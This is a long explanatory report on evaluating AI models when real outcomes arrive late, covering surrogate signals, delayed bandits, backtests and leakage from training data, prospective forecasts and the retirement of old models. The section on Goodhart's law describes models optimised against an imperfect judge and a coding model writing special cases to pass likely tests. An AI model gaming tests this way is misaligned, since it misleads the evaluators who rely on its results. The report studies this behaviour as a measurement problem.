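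According to Sigerson and colleagues, the best signal is often an early measurement of the outcome itself, such as using a week's use of a service to predict six months' use. A program's crashes in its first month would be a similar signal. The participants expected early measurements to work less well for rare events and for new or radically changed products, and a new generation of model may well count as a radical change.

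*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) shows the value of using real outcomes to learn how early signals relate to later results. It describes how the *Boston Globe* chose which digital subscribers to offer discounts. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on the revenue the newspaper earned over 18 months. Choosing discounts to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the existing policy.

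### Choosing between models while their quality changes

A company that repeatedly chooses between models faces a bandit problem. In each round it picks one of K options of unknown value and learns only how that option turned out. Its regret is the total it loses compared with always picking the option that is best at the time. If the options never change, a delay of D rounds adds little regret in the long run, because the company picks without feedback for about D rounds and then learns normally.

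The delay does much more harm if the options change. Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, consider an environment that changes every D rounds. Each outcome arrives D rounds after the choice, by which time the environment has changed. The company only learns how good the options used to be, so it can't learn to choose well however long it continues.

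If changes are less frequent, the company can learn between them, but it pays for the delay again after each one. For Γ changes in T rounds, the worst-case regret of any method that uses only final outcomes is at least of the order of

min{T, √(K(Γ + 1)T) + (Γ + 1)D}

Vernade and colleagues then add a signal that arrives immediately. The probability that an option produces a given signal may change abruptly, but the probability of success after each signal stays fixed, whichever option produced it. In their example, a website recommends books. The chance that a user will download a book changes with its popularity, but someone who has downloaded it is always equally likely to read it. The website can therefore learn the link between downloads and reading once, and only has to measure downloads again after popularity changes.

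In each round, their algorithm does the following:

1. For each option, it calculates how often each signal occurred in the last W rounds. Older signals may predate a change, so it ignores them.
2. For each signal, it calculates the average outcome from every case whose outcome has arrived, however old. The link doesn't change, so old cases are as informative as recent ones.
3. It raises each average by a margin that shrinks as more outcomes arrive, and assumes the most favourable mix of signals that the recent data allow.
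4. It multiplies each signal's probability by its raised average, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total.

Without the third step, this is the calculation that gave 33% for the new model. The added optimism makes the algorithm try options it has little data on. Otherwise, it might drop a good model after a few unlucky tests.

With this method, the delay adds to the company's losses roughly once for each type of signal, not again after every change. In simulations with 8,000 rounds, three changes and delays of up to 1,000 rounds, the algorithm and a close variant outperformed every other method without inside information. When delays were long, even a method given the exact times of the changes kept adding losses at a steady rate, because it didn't use the signals.

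Vernade and colleagues also tested the algorithm when the signal was random in some rounds and the outcome depended directly on the option. The algorithm still worked when this happened in 10% of rounds. At 30%, in one test without delays or changes, it failed to learn that the option with the better signals succeeded less often (52% of the time, against 56% for the other option). An ordinary method that used only outcomes did learn this. Signals are therefore most useful when outcomes arrive too late to use, and can do harm when outcomes are available in time.

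### When the link itself changes

Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, investigated which part of this arrangement has to stay fixed. They found that only the link matters. If the link can vary arbitrarily, the best regret that any method can guarantee grows as √((K + D)T), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the same as without signals. If the link is fixed and there are S possible signals, the regret grows as

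√((K + min{S, D})T)

These results hold whether the options' signals follow a fixed pattern or change arbitrarily. The method can therefore still be useful when a new model passes far more or far fewer tests than its predecessor, as long as passing relates to the later outcome in the same way.

With ten options, two signals and a delay of 1,000 rounds, K + D is 1,010 and K + S is 12, so a fixed link between signals and outcomes improves the guarantee by a factor of about nine. If there are more possible signals than rounds of delay, the guarantee doesn't improve, because the company has to learn what each signal means from its own outcomes. It can do that quickly for "pass" and "fail", but not for a thousand different test reports.

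A pass-or-fail result may hide important differences between two models. The surrogate index eases this problem by combining many measurements into one predicted outcome. Using more measurements makes Prentice's criterion more plausible, but the formula for combining them also has to come from old cases.

An early signal can still be useful if its link to the late outcome changes slowly rather than arbitrarily, which is the worst case. But estimates of that link go out of date, just as success rates do. If the share of passing cases that later succeed falls by half a percentage point a month and outcomes take 24 months, even the newest cases with known outcomes overstate the current share by 12 percentage points.

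### Why optimising against a signal weakens it

The link between an early signal and a late outcome is usually measured while people are only observing the signal. Once they start trying to improve the signal, they may do so without improving the outcome, a problem known as Goodhart's law. One of the workshop participants gave Sigerson and colleagues an example. Users who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60, so a platform might send everyone a notification every seven days. This raises activity on day seven, but the past link no longer predicts activity on day 60.

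Retrying can have this effect even without retraining. Suppose a model gets 100 tasks. It can solve 50 of them, and each attempt at those has a 50% chance of producing a sound solution that passes the test. It can't solve the other 50, but each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a flawed solution that passes anyway. With one attempt per task, about 91% of the passes are sound. If the company allows up to 20 attempts per task and keeps the first pass, it gets about 82 passes, of which only 61% are sound. The pass rate triples, but slightly more than half of the added passes are flawed, because each retry is another chance for a flawed solution to pass.

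Training a model to pass the test can weaken the link further, because training reinforces whatever produces a pass. A coding model might learn to write special cases for likely tests. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect in 2022 by optimising language models against an imperfect automatic judge. They treated a second, larger judge, which the optimisation didn't use, as the true standard. As optimisation continued, the true score rose and then fell, while the imperfect judge's score kept rising. The true standard was also a model, not a real-world outcome, but the experiment shows that a signal can stop being a good guide as models are optimised against it.

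Using several signals makes such shortcuts harder. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. Clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product, but it is less likely to increase the time people spend on the seller's website. Similarly, a company can keep a second test that nobody uses for training or selecting outputs. If the pass rate on the first test rises from 50% to 80% while results on the second stay the same, then even before any outcomes arrive, the company has reason to doubt the 33% forecast.

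### Checking the link with partial outcomes

The first few outcomes of a new model are too few to measure its success rate precisely, but they may be enough to show that early signals no longer predict late outcomes as they used to. Athey and colleagues test Prentice's criterion by checking whether the treatment still predicts the outcome among people with the same early signals. With nine months of early data, the nine-year employment rate was 2.4 percentage points higher for people in the GAIN programme than for people in the control group with similar early signals, so the signals did not capture the whole effect. With 18 months of data, the difference was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

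For AI models, the evaluator would compare the outcomes of old and new outputs that had the same test result. Suppose the company knows that 40% of the old model's outputs that passed the test later succeeded. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25%, using a one-sided statistical test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs the outcomes of about 60 of the new model's passes. If only 12% of outcomes are known when the new model is replaced, as with a mean delay of 24 months and six months of service, the model would need more than 500 passes to provide that many outcomes by then.

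Early outcomes may not be typical of later ones, so models should be compared on outputs of the same age, for instance by counting how many of the items each model approved had failed within six months. If no final outcomes arrive that early, an intermediate milestone can be used instead, such as whether a molecule that passed a computer test also works in animals.

A company also has to act on some outputs that fail the test, because otherwise it never learns how many of them would have succeeded. It could use a small random sample of these outputs where mistakes do little harm, as with research ideas or internal software, but it could not responsibly do this with a drug that failed a safety test.

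These checks can miss cases where early signals stop predicting late outcomes, particularly when the failure appears late. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms' validation studies often have too little data to detect violations of the assumptions. Platforms also tend to stop bad experiments early, so they have fewer long-term results for harmful changes than for helpful ones. Similarly, a company that quickly withdraws models with poor signals will have few long-term results for them, so it will know least about how well the signals work for the models it most needs to reject.

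## Testing new models on old cases with known outcomes

Outcomes that arrive too late to help one model's users can still help evaluators judge the next model. In a backtest, an evaluator gives a new model only the information that people had at the time of a past case, then compares its answer with the known outcome. Suppose a drug company took 50 molecules into human trials between 2012 and 2018 and now knows which worked. It can show a new model the data from before each trial, ask which molecules will succeed, and score the answers the same day. It can reuse the same trial results to test every later model.

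### The steps of a backtest

The evaluator collects past decisions, including those that went badly, and works out what people knew at the time. The new model then handles these cases with the tools and instructions it will have in normal use, and the evaluator compares its answers with what happened.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tests models on 287 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, all asked as of 1 July 2026. One question was whether the first estimate of British economic growth in the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. The quarter was already over, but the statistics office did not publish its estimate until 13 August.

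Recreating the information available at the time took the most work. The researchers built an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before July, along with the last version of each relevant Wikipedia article from before then. Models could also search the live web, but an AI reviewer read each page first, without seeing the question or the answer. The reviewer withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages because they contained later information or their dates were unclear.

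The forecasts' Brier score was the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. The best model's score was about 31% lower than that. On 54 questions that people were also betting on, the leading models did about as well as the market.

The test measured the whole system, including how each model used search. Models that read more pages gained more from searching, while Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate without any tools, read less than one page per question and gained little. One weakness is that some questions were written when the outcomes were already available, which may have affected the choice of questions.

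Reusing old cases can also inflate a system's score. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, start-ups rerun their forecasting systems on the same past questions to see which instructions work best. If a company tries 20 versions that are all right 60% of the time on 100 cases, and their results are independent, the best will typically score about 69% by luck. To measure that version's accuracy, the company needs a second set of cases that it hasn't used for tuning.

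### When the model already knows the result

A backtest is meaningless if the model has read the outcome. One way this can happen is through search. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, apparently because the search engine ranked old pages using information about what became important later. Wang, Wang and Deng avoid this in their archive by ranking pages using only text from before the forecast date.

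The other way is through training, which is harder to control because restricting a model's search doesn't remove what it learned in training. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026, *JMIR AI*) shows how much models can tell about a trial from very little text. The study covered 250 cancer trials published between 2005 and 2023, of which 58.4% had met their main goal. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 had to label each trial positive or negative. In some versions, the researchers reversed the result in the abstract to see whether the models would follow the text or their memory.

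| What the model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96–97% |
| Title only | 79–88% |
| Only the DOI, a code that identifies the paper | 63–67% |
| Title and abstract with the result reversed | 96–99%, judged by the reversed result |
| The same, plus the original DOI | 95–99%, judged by the reversed result |

With the abstract, the models only had to read the result, so this was not a test of forecasting. The title-only figures are more worrying for backtests. Only 13 titles needed changing when the researchers reversed the results, so few can have stated the result outright. Even if the models got all 13 right, they were right on roughly 78% to 87% of the others. The models may have inferred some of these answers from the treatment and the disease, and remembered others. A company that backtested a model on these trials couldn't tell the inferred answers from the remembered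 ones, and might credit them all to foresight.

The DOI results are weaker evidence. Always answering "positive" would have been right 58.4% of the time, and the confidence intervals for Gemini's and Claude's accuracy include that figure. But all three models called successful trials positive more often than failed ones (76% against 45% for GPT-5.2), so they did get some information from the DOI. Windisch points out that they need not have remembered the trial, because a DOI can reveal the journal and year.

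Even a faint memory can inflate a score considerably. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat the model's forecast as a mixture of an honest forecast and the remembered outcome, with weight w on the memory. The remaining squared error is (1 − w)² times the honest error b, so the leak reduces the error by

b × w(2 − w)

Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would have given an event a 30% chance, and the event happened. The squared error is 0.7², or 0.49. If w, the weight on the remembered outcome, is 0.5, the forecast rises to 65% and the squared error falls by three-quarters, to 0.12. Leakage reduces the error most when the outcome was a surprise, because the error without leakage would have been large. A leaky backtest therefore exaggerates a model's ability to predict surprising outcomes, which is the ability that would make it valuable as a forecaster.

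Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of an open model on the same text, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes of certain events. One such document per event improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. With the most documents per event, the gain was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth. The formula predicted most of this pattern but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions.

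### Keeping the answer out

The obvious remedy is to use only cases whose outcomes came after the model's training ended. Developers publish a training cutoff date, but Paleka and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee that later information is absent from the training data. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, but when they told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. It may have guessed, since the press was already discussing the visit in October. Using only outcomes from after the model's release is safer, but then there are no usable cases on the day it comes out, when customers are deciding whether to switch.

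A backtest that rules out leakage can't test forecasts longer than the time since the model's training data ended. For example, a drug trial that began in 2022 and reported in September 2026 can be used to test a model trained on data up to January 2026, because that data can't include the result. But the data may include four years of news about the drug, so the test measures an eight-month forecast rather than a four-year one. To test two-year forecasts, an evaluator has to wait until two years after the training cutoff, and by then the model will usually have been replaced. Backtests therefore remove the delay only for evaluators who accept shorter forecasts or some risk of leakage.

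Researchers can run longer tests by training a model on older text alone. Zhang and Stadie object that this can't evaluate an existing frontier model, and that a model old enough not to have seen any of the outcomes would be too outdated to stand in for one. Such a model is still useful for studying whether a training method produces good forecasters, but not for deciding whether to buy a current model.

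Another option is to mask identifying details, as researchers in finance have done. This works best when the details don't matter to the answer. A chemist can't hide a molecule's structure from a model judging it, and a trial's target, disease and design may be enough to identify the trial. Masking also removes information that a person would legitimately have used, so a low score on masked cases could reflect either the missing information or the model's poor judgment.

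Telling the model to ignore what it learned later is the easiest remedy, but also the least reliable. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably tell when a fact in their memory became known. It instead proposes a program that splits the model's reasoning into separate claims and accepts only those it can date to before the forecast. That should catch explicit use of later facts, but a memory could still influence how the model weighs the remaining claims.

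### Measuring the leak instead

If evaluators can't prevent a model from knowing the outcomes, they can try to estimate how much that knowledge helped. They usually do this by comparing the model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions that resolved before their cutoffs. When only questions that resolved after the cutoffs counted, the ranking of the models changed considerably, and Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth.

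However, Zhang and Stadie show that such a gap doesn't prove leakage. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so the answers couldn't have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, probably because the models have more information about the period just before their training ended. Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone can't distinguish this legitimate knowledge from leakage, however many questions there are.

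A comparison model can help separate leakage from the legitimate benefit of recent knowledge. Suppose the new model's squared error is 0.05 lower on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones. For a second model that can't have read any of the answers, the same difference is 0.03. If legitimate knowledge fades at the same rate in both models, the remaining 0.02 is leakage. An older model can serve as the comparison, which is one reason to keep old models available. But it has to be good enough to benefit from recent knowledge, or the method will count that benefit as leakage. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, their leakage estimate for one model rose to 0.055, although a better-matched comparison had shown no significant leakage.

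Evaluators can also look for a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. GPT-5.5's advantage over archived forecasts from related models fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, which suggests leakage. Five other models showed no significant leakage, but the tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 or more, so smaller leaks remain possible.

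Backtests of research ideas call for the same caution. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 74% for periods it might have read about and 73% for later ones. The interval for the difference runs from −5 to +9 percentage points, and the periods differ in how many papers they contain, so the paper doesn't claim that its test is free of leakage.

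### Options that nobody tried

Old cases have known outcomes only for the options people tried. This is a problem when testing a model that has to choose what to do, even if the model has no memory of those outcomes. If a laboratory made molecule A and the new model would have chosen molecule B, the result for A doesn't show whether B would have worked.

The simplest response is to keep only the cases where the two choices match. These may be unrepresentative, so statisticians use inverse-propensity weighting, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson developed for surveys in 1952. Each matching case counts in inverse proportion to how likely the match was. If there are n past cases, the new model's estimated success rate is

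(1/n) × Σ mᵢyᵢ/pᵢ

Here mᵢ is 1 if the choices match in case i and 0 otherwise, yᵢ is 1 if the past choice succeeded and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability that the past decision-maker would pick the new model's option in a case like i.

Suppose there are 1,000 past cases, half easy and half hard. The laboratory picked the option the new model prefers in 16% of easy cases and 4% of hard ones, which leaves 80 easy matches and 20 hard ones. Of these, 60 easy cases and 5 hard ones succeeded. The success rate among the 100 usable cases is 65%, which is too high because easy cases are overrepresented. Dividing the successes in each group by that group's match rate corrects for this. The weighted estimate is (60/0.16 + 5/0.04)/1,000, or 50%, which is correct for an even mix of easy and hard cases.

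The estimate is also much less precise than is usual for 1,000 cases. Each success in a hard case counts 25 times, so one more such success would raise the result by 2.5 percentage points. The standard error is about seven points, the same as for a simple random sample of roughly 48 cases.

The method requires the probability of each past choice, but laboratories rarely choose at random or record how likely they were to choose something else. An analyst can estimate these probabilities from past behaviour, but the result will be biased if chemists relied on knowledge that isn't in the data. The method also works poorly for long projects. If a project involves ten decisions and the new model makes the same choice half the time at each one, only about one project in 1,000 will match throughout. For open-ended work such as writing a program, an exact match will almost never occur.

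In a simulation, evaluators can go back and try the option that wasn't taken, which they can't do in the real world. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) do this in *ForecastBench-Sim* with Freeciv, a strategy game about rival civilizations. They copy a saved game, change one thing, such as a civilization's form of government, and play on to see what happens. But the game's rules are much simpler than biology or the economy, so good results in the game are weak evidence about drugs or research.

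### Molecules that nobody has made

If past decision-makers would never have picked an option, such as a molecule nobody has made, pᵢ is zero and weighting can't help. This is the most serious limit of backtests, because a model that surpasses people will do so partly by choosing options they would not have considered.

A backtest may reveal less about such a model the better the model is. If the laboratory in the example had picked the new model's option in only 1% of cases, ten of the 1,000 cases would be usable. Those would be the cases where the model agreed with the chemists, so the backtest would leave out its most original choices.

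Asking a model to rediscover past successes has a similar flaw. An evaluator could give it the data available in 2005 and check whether it proposes a drug that later reached the market. If it proposes a better molecule that nobody ever made, the evaluator will mark it wrong. Rediscovery is a useful minimum test because it shows that a model can find some of what people found. It can't show how far the model goes beyond them, because that requires someone to make the new molecule and wait for the result.

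### Registering a forecast and waiting

In a prospective test, researchers record a model's forecast before anyone knows the outcome and give it to someone who can't change it. The outcome therefore can't have leaked into the model's training data or other inputs. The wait can be short if the outcome is due soon, as with a drug trial in its last months.

In July 2026, BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials. By October it had been right in five of six, according to the Reuters report carried by KSL. It correctly predicted successes for a melanoma vaccine and a pneumococcal vaccine, failures for Novartis's del-desiran and Novo Nordisk's ziltivekimab, and a weak benefit for the heart drug Wainua. It wrongly expected Novartis's pelacarsen to succeed.

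Giving the forecasts to a news agency in advance makes this better evidence than a backtest of the same size, but six trials are very few. Tossing a coin for each trial would get at least five right about 11% of the time, and the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 36% to almost 100%. Chance is also a low standard, because investors and doctors know something about these drugs. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time would get at least five of six right 42% of the time.

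The company also predicted failure in four trials due to report by the end of 2026, two of Biogen's litifilimab in lupus and two of zasocitinib in bowel diseases. Coin tosses would get nine out of ten predictions right only about 1% of the time. But two trials of the same drug often succeed or fail together, so these four may provide little more evidence than two. Biogen's head of clinical development for the area suggested that a program relying on past data may tend to predict failure in lupus, where few drugs have succeeded. If so, correct predictions for the lupus trials would show little about how well the program can assess the drug itself.

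After pelacarsen failed, the company's co-founder said "we got the mechanism wrong". If the company corrects the mistake, the six forecasts will have come from the previous version of its system.

Larger competitions can provide hundreds of forecasts. In *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set up a contest in which anyone can submit forecasts of trial results before a three-month window. Only trials that first report results during the window count. To check that nothing had leaked out earlier, a researcher spent two to four hours on each of 50 trials and found one possible early result, in a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

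They also prepared two sets of past trials, one with results that first appeared after January 2025 and one with results that first appeared after August 2025. On the later set, language models were better than simple statistical methods at predicting whether a treatment would beat its comparison (72–74% accuracy against 62–68%), but worse at predicting whether a trial would meet a stated goal (58–59% against 66–68%). Guessing would give 50% in both cases. So language models don't have a general advantage here yet, although the tests used models from 2025.

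Training for Claude Opus 4.5 ran to August 2025, so its training data may have included some results from the earlier set. Opus came first among the three main language models on four of six measures in that set and on none in the later set, which looks like leakage. But most of the fall in accuracy on stated goals probably came from harder trials, since GPT-5's accuracy fell almost as much (from 78% to 58%) as that of Opus (from 80% to 58%).

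### Short-range and long-range skill

The best evidence on current models comes from questions that resolve within weeks or months. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of every model, the institute reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

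The institute cautions that its superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgment. Because many systems enter every two weeks, one may also beat the superforecasters' score by chance. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objections are reasonable.

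A direct contest on the forecasting site Metaculus had a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times.

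Benchmarks like these can keep up with new models. ForecastBench publishes preliminary scores after about ten days and full scores after 50, usually well before a model is replaced. But such benchmarks can't show directly whether a system that forecasts the next two months well can also forecast the next ten years well.

In people, some skill at short-range forecasting carries over to longer ranges. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters distinguished between events that would and wouldn't happen as well at 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did at 60. That is encouraging, but 300 days is short compared with a drug programme, and AI systems may be good at short-range questions for different reasons than people are. Reading every news report within minutes, for example, gives a system a large advantage in forecasting next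 week but perhaps very little in forecasting the next decade.

In Lee and colleagues' simulated worlds, nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead. The second score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%, so any skill they had at short range was gone by the end of the game. The models were also overconfident about rare events at long range. In one analysis, the model gave treasury values only a 10% chance of falling below a certain level, and about half of them did.

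To find out whether the best short-range forecasters are also the best at long range, researchers need both kinds of forecast from the same models. ForecastBench keeps models' original forecasts, so its archive could eventually provide some of this evidence.

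## Keeping old models testable and replacing them in a controlled way

An evaluator who can run the old and new models side by side can measure how they differ instead of guessing. Readers of published research often can't do this because the provider has replaced or withdrawn the tested model by the time the results appear.

### How old the published evidence is

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies that came out between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints, which researchers post before peer review. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model family already had a newer version. Only seven studies named a version precisely enough to identify the model, and only three clearly repeated any of their tests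 on a successor.

Iacono chose the studies for variety rather than at random and coded them alone, so these counts don't describe the whole field. Dating each study by its newest model also makes some look more current than they are, because most of their results may come from older models.

Other researchers can still rerun a superseded model, but they can't rerun a retired one unless they have its files. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for the names of the 50 most used models and looked up when each would be withdrawn. They found 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. About 42% of the mentions were of a model that its provider had retired by publication or would retire within two years. Only 2.9% were of a model already retired at publication, so the problem usually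 arises later, when someone tries to check or extend the work.

The 42% is probably too low because Wolfrath and colleagues treated models without an announced retirement date as if they would never retire, rather than as censored cases. The largest group is about 1,300 papers on GPT-4o. OpenAI planned to shut down the first API version of that model on 23 October 2026, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), and the August 2024 version is due to follow in January. The researchers used the August version to extract the model names, so their study will soon be harder to repeat.

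Models can disappear even faster from hosting services, which run other developers' models for a fee. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) used one such service to test how consistently open-weight models identify the structure of a prompt. The measurements ended on 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the service had withdrawn 10 of the 15 models named in the study, including four of the eight in its main table.

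Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and could still use them to find mistakes in the analysis, but checking one claim required running the models again. An earlier version of the study had reported that DeepSeek's models were inaccessible. Sarkar later suspected that a 60-second limit in the study's own software had cut off their answers, but couldn't confirm this because the service had retired the DeepSeek model by then. Sarkar therefore withdrew the claim that the models were inaccessible.

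### The Oxford study of health advice

In February 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford published a trial of how well chatbots help the public with medical decisions. They gave nearly 1,300 people doctor-written descriptions of patients and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do (University of Oxford, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026). Some participants, chosen at random, used a chatbot, and the rest used whatever other sources they liked.

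The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. When the researchers gave these models the full description directly, the models named the right condition 95% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. People using the models named it less than 35% of the time, compared with more than 40% in the control group. The models alone chose the right next step in 56% of cases, compared with 44% for people using them.

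The trial took place in late 2024 and the paper came out on 9 February 2026. Four days later, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* reports that the technology columnist Kevin Roose pointed out how old the tested models were, and that the computer scientist Mark Finlayson said AI research can have "a very short shelf life". In a New York Times article reprinted by The Star as *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that current models are much better at answering health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

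Those claims rest on OpenAI's own data. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that peer-reviewed studies are needed because otherwise the only checks on AI systems are "internal to the firms themselves".

Some critics set the limit much lower than 14 months. Prasad, in *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, calls a different medical study obsolete because its latest tests were four months old when it was published. That complaint is reasonable for a ranking of chatbots, but as a general rule it would exclude almost every study that waits to see what happens to patients.

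Whether the Oxford result still holds depends on why people did badly. According to The Star, about half of the mistakes seemed to happen because participants left out important information. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, told Science News that the models' medical knowledge would have been hard to improve and that "the problem was interaction with people". If he is right, more medical knowledge in a successor would help little, but better questions could help a good deal. OpenAI's figure shows that its newer models ask more often, but only another trial with people can show whether users then make better decisions. Each participant would need only a short session, so most of the delay would come from analysis and review.

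### Which findings age quickly

Iacono proposes judging the age of each claim separately instead of the age of the paper. The table applies his four categories to the Oxford study.

| Type of finding | Example | How quickly it is likely to age |
|---|---|---|
| Current ability or ranking | users of these three models named the right condition about a third of the time | quickly, with the next major model |
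| Behaviour of a product | how often a chatbot asks a follow-up question | quickly, whenever the provider changes the product |
| Pattern of errors | a small change in wording leads to very different advice | varies, so it needs retesting |
| Effects on people | users leave out symptoms that matter | slowly, unless the product changes how people describe symptoms |

Nobody has yet tested these categories against findings that researchers later replicated. The study's most durable result is probably its methodological finding that testing a model without users can greatly overstate how much the model helps them.

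Some error patterns appear in many models. Researchers at Mass General Brigham gave 21 models the same 29 clinical cases during 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but the models were poor at listing the other conditions that could explain the symptoms. Evaluators should therefore check later models for this weakness, without assuming it remains.

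### Fixed versions and archived weights

An old model stays testable only if testers know exactly which model it was. A dated version, or snapshot, is meant to stay the same for as long as the provider offers it. An alias such as "chat-latest" refers to whatever model the provider currently assigns to it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) used "chat-latest" to test ChatGPT and notes that the alias doesn't identify a fixed model.

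The provider also has to keep the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights is cheap, but Anthropic says that the cost of offering models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number. The promise means the company could bring a model back, but it doesn't give outsiders access. Zvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, adds that the promise would lapse if the company failed, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights.

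Anthropic's one exception is Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users, and to developers on request, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic makes no such commitment for other models. It retired Opus 4.1 in August 2026, less than a year after release, under a policy that guarantees 60 days' notice, according to AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever*.

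In May 2026, OpenAI gave users 90 days' notice before removing o3 from ChatGPT and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5. In October, 量子位 reports, a GPT-4o supporter called on the company to adopt an archive policy for retired models and to release GPT-4o's weights, but not its training data or methods. Supporters mostly miss using the model, but researchers could use the released weights to repeat the Oxford trial. However, OpenAI would lose control of the model and could not correct a dangerous fault in every copy.

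Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models for work that must stay reproducible, and storing a copy of the weights with the paper. Researchers then have to pay for the hardware to run the models. They also need to save the instructions, settings, tools and databases, because the weights are only one part of the system. An archive lets people test an old model on new questions, but they still have to wait just as long for real-world outcomes.

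### Bridging studies

Drug regulators use the term "bridging study" for a small additional trial that helps a company apply results from one region to patients in another. An AI evaluator can similarly connect two models by giving both the same cases. Iacono suggests a procedure that doesn't require repeating a whole study:

1. Before running the new model, choose a small set of cases that could change the conclusion, including difficult ones and those where a mistake would be dangerous.
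2. Run the new model on them under the recorded conditions of the original study.
3. Publish the result with its date, whether or not it supports the original conclusion, and leave the original analysis unchanged.

Rerunning the old model alongside the new one helps show whether a difference in results comes from the new model or from another change, such as an update to the testing software.

Using the same cases makes the comparison more precise. Suppose two models each answer 200 cases, and the old one gets 60% right and the new one 66%. If they had answered different cases, the difference of six points would have a standard error of 4.8 points. On shared cases, what matters is how often they disagree. If only the new model is right on 24 cases and only the old one on 12, the standard error is

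√(24 + 12 − (24 − 12)²/200) / 200

or about three points. With different cases, the evaluator would need about 2.6 times as many to be equally precise. The difference also applies only to cases like these. If the evaluator picked mostly hard ones, it won't match the difference in everyday use.

Estimates of change across several models can become unreliable if an evaluator compares each model only with the one before, using new cases each time, because the errors accumulate. If each comparison has a standard error of three points, the standard error of the total change after four replacements is √4 × 3, or six points. Comparing the first model directly with the fifth keeps it near three. The first model's saved answers are enough for this comparison if the fifth model is tested on the original questions, but by then those questions may be in its training data. A comparison on new questions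 requires running the first model again.

Bridging studies sometimes find that newer models are no better than older ones. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on the same 45 medical cases, ten times each. The models had to decide whether each patient needed emergency care, other medical care or only self-care. The most accurate, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time. Newer models were no more accurate overall, although some improved at recognising self-care cases.

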